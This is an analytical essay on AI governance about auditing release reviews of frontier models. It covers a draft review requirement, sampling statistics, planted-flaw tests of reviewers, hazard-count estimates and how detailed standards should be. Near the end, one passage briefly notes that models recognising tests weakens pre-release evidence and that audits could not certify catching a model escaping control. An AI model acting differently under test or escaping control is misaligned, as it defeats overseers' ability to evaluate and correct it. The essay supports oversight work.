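A typical general rule would be, "The developer shall assess risks appropriately before releasing a model." An auditor could confirm little more than that the developer had written something called a risk assessment. Definitions help only a little. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the auditor still has to decide what was necessary.

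The more specific version below is the author's illustration. No law or standard contains it, although several parts borrow from existing texts.

| Element | Draft wording |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The developer completes a release review before anyone outside the test team, including its own staff, can use a new or changed model. A change counts if it involves further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, weaker safeguards or a new group of users. |
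| Responsible person | The executive in charge of the product signs the release decision and answers for it. |
| Evidence | The file lists the hazards considered, including rejected ones and the reasons. It contains test results for the exact version due for release, and the findings of a second team that searched for hazards separately. |
| Threshold | Before testing, the file states the highest failure rate the developer will accept for each hazard. For hazards on the standard's own list, that rate can't exceed the standard's limit. The tests must show with 95% confidence that the model meets it. |
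| Independent reviewer | A reviewer whose pay and job don't depend on the release reads the file, reruns a random tenth of the tests, and records agreement or an objection. Only the board can overrule an objection, and it must give written reasons. |
| Record | The developer keeps the file for ten years after release. |
| Expiry | Approval ends after six months. It ends sooner if the model changes as described under "Trigger", if an incident reveals a hazard missing from the file, or if an assumption in the file proves false. |

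The trigger for a review probably makes the most difference. If engineers let an existing model send emails, it can do new kinds of damage, so the draft requires a review even though they haven't retrained the model and might not think of the change as a release. The Illinois General Assembly lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, but they must describe how they decide.

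A full review of every small update would be slow, so a standard could allow a shorter review for a version that is no riskier than an earlier one. Samwald and colleagues allow something similar if quick tests give no higher scores and the developer knows of no other relevant difference. Their code normally requires the earlier version to have had a full assessment. Otherwise, twenty updates could each raise a dangerous score by 1%, which is small enough to ignore, and together raise it by 22%.

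Making one person responsible isn't enough. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The draft requirement makes the product's executive own the risk because that person can change the product. But that person also has a reason to launch on time, so the draft has someone else make the objection. In the code's suggested structure, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.

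The six-month limit comes from the code, which generally requires an updated report at least that often for a developer's most capable models. The ten years match the code's retention period for technical documentation. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. An approval might assume, for example, that only paying business customers can use the model. If the developer then opened a free version to the public, the approval would end that day, even if the model had not changed.

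### What a sample of 25 releases can show

An auditor visits a developer that made 200 releases last year, 20 of them without a review. She draws 25 at random and asks for the files. The first release she draws has a 180 in 200 chance of being one that had a review. If it did, the second has a chance of 179 in 199, and so on. The chance that she misses all 20 skipped reviews is therefore:

C(180, 25) / C(200, 25) = (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (156/176) ≈ 0.06

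Here C(180, 25) is the number of ways to choose 25 releases from the 180 that had a review, and C(200, 25) is the number of ways to choose 25 from all 200. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when an auditor draws items without putting them back. A developer that skipped a tenth of its reviews would have about a 6% chance of getting a clean result. The chance rises quickly if it skipped fewer:

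| Skipped reviews out of 200 | Chance that 25 files miss them all | Chance that 90 files miss them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6% | Under 0.001% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 51% | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 55% |

The last row is the most worrying, because the one release that skipped its review could be the developer's most powerful new model. A random sample is no more likely to include that release than a minor update. The auditor should therefore check the major releases and randomly sample the rest.

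The auditor can do better still by checking all 200 versions for a review file instead of a sample. The computers that run the models log every version they serve, so a short script could match those logs against the review files and list any version without one. She could then spend her time reading 25 files closely to see whether the tests match the version, whether the developer set the limits before testing, and whether the reviewer reran a tenth of the tests. Timestamps kept by the reviewer would help her spot files written after the fact. An audit can establish with high confidence that the reviews took place and followed the rule, as long as the logs are genuine.

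### Does the review catch the harms that matter?

Now suppose the developer reviewed all 200 releases and every file is complete. Ten releases had a serious flaw. The reviewers caught and blocked four, and the other six went out to customers. The auditor sees 196 approvals and four refusals. She would see the same numbers if only four releases had been flawed and the reviewers had caught them all. She would need to know how many releases were flawed to tell a good review from a poor one.

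Rules for AI often have this gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into specific checks and classifies each as either a control, which covers processes and documents, or a test, which covers how the system performs. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over from the system. None of the oversight checks measures how often operators notice that they should take over.

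An auditor could measure how well a review catches flaws by giving the reviewers 30 disguised versions of a model, each with a known flaw, mixed in with ordinary releases. If they caught 27, their detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. This result would be much stronger evidence that the review works than a complete file, but it would cover only the kinds of flaw the auditor thought to plant.

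Using a second search team, as the draft requirement does, makes it possible to estimate roughly how many hazards nobody has listed. Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's hazards. If it has also found two-thirds of all hazards, the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. That estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things, as the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. A second team with a different background, such as nurses or fraud investigators, would make the estimate more credible.

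After release, an auditor can check whether the file listed the hazard involved in each incident. If only three of a year's twelve incidents involved a listed hazard, the developer's search for hazards was poor, even if the paperwork is in order. The EU code helps with this check because a developer's final report on a serious incident must include the root cause and any safeguards that failed. The report should reach the AI Office within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

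Outsiders can find incidents that the developer misses. Samwald and colleagues' code generally requires signatories to give suitable independent evaluators free access to released models. The developer can't normally delay publication of the results for more than 30 business days or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

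These methods work best for harms that are fairly common. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no incidents to trace, and a planted flaw can only imitate what people imagine the catastrophe would look like. All the evidence from before release is also weaker if models can recognise tests. An auditor could reasonably certify that a developer's review catches most planted security flaws, but would have little basis for certifying that it would catch the first sign of a model escaping control.

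### How detailed should a standard be?

The sample requirement is much longer than "assess risks appropriately", and parts of it will go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* sets out the trade-off. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes. General principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but regulators have to judge each case, and developers can't be sure what regulators will decide. "Drive at a reasonable speed" never needs updating, but a police officer would find it much harder to enforce than a limit of 70 miles per hour.

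The same paper recommends starting mostly with principles for frontier AI and adding more rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still new. But it also calls for close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. Without that oversight, a company can call almost anything appropriate. The oversight may not happen, because the AI Office's evaluation unit is so small.

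Standards bodies' record on revision supports the worry about outdated rules:

| Standard | Editions | Years between editions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | 1998–2000, 2010, early 2027 (expected) | About 10, then about 17 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2005, 2013, 2022 | 8, then 9 |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | 2019, 2025 | 6 |
| UL 4600 | 2020, 2022, 2023 | 2, then 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | None yet |
| EN 18286 | 2026, three years after the first request for AI standards | None yet |

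Revisions also take time to reach companies. If a standard had set its AI tests in 2019 and been revised on the same schedule as ISO/IEC 27701, which gives certified companies three years to switch, some developers could still be using those tests in 2028.

UL revised UL 4600, the standard for driverless cars and similar products, twice in three years, so a standard doesn't have to change slowly. Developers revise their own frameworks quickly too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five of them with the EU code, using versions that all date from April to September 2025. But a company that can rewrite its framework in a month can also relax a limit just before it would block a release.

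Detailed requirements can set a minimum above what companies already do, so they don't necessarily lock in poor practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The code also allows equivalent security measures, which leaves room for better methods, but an auditor then has to judge whether a replacement is equivalent.

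A general standard can also lock in poor practice. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. If every developer tested its models only in English, a rule requiring best practice might permit that for years. For model evaluations, they require the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice. But to enforce this, an auditor would need to know the research well enough to name a better method.

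Templates have a similar weakness. METR (2025) has released an example safety framework into the public domain, so developers can copy it. This saves a small company a lot of work, but an auditor then has to find out whether the company thought about its own model.

The code's rule on responsibilities is a good compromise. It sets a general duty to define who manages risk, then describes a specific arrangement that is easy to check. A developer that adopts this arrangement, adapted to its own risks, is presumed to have met the duty, while one with a different structure can still comply but has to show that it does. Even this needed more explanation, and the European Commission published its report on the rule, with a detailed checklist, 15 months after the code.

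Some parts of the sample requirement would go out of date much faster than others. The reasons for requiring an independent reviewer, a ten-year record and an expiry date are unlikely to change much by 2030, so the main text of a standard could set out those requirements in detail. The list of hazards, the tests and the numerical limits belong in an annex that the standards body must renew every six months. If it misses a deadline, the old limits should stay in force as a minimum, and every new certificate should state that they are out of date. This notice would embarrass the committee a little and prompt buyers to ask the developer which newer tests it had run.
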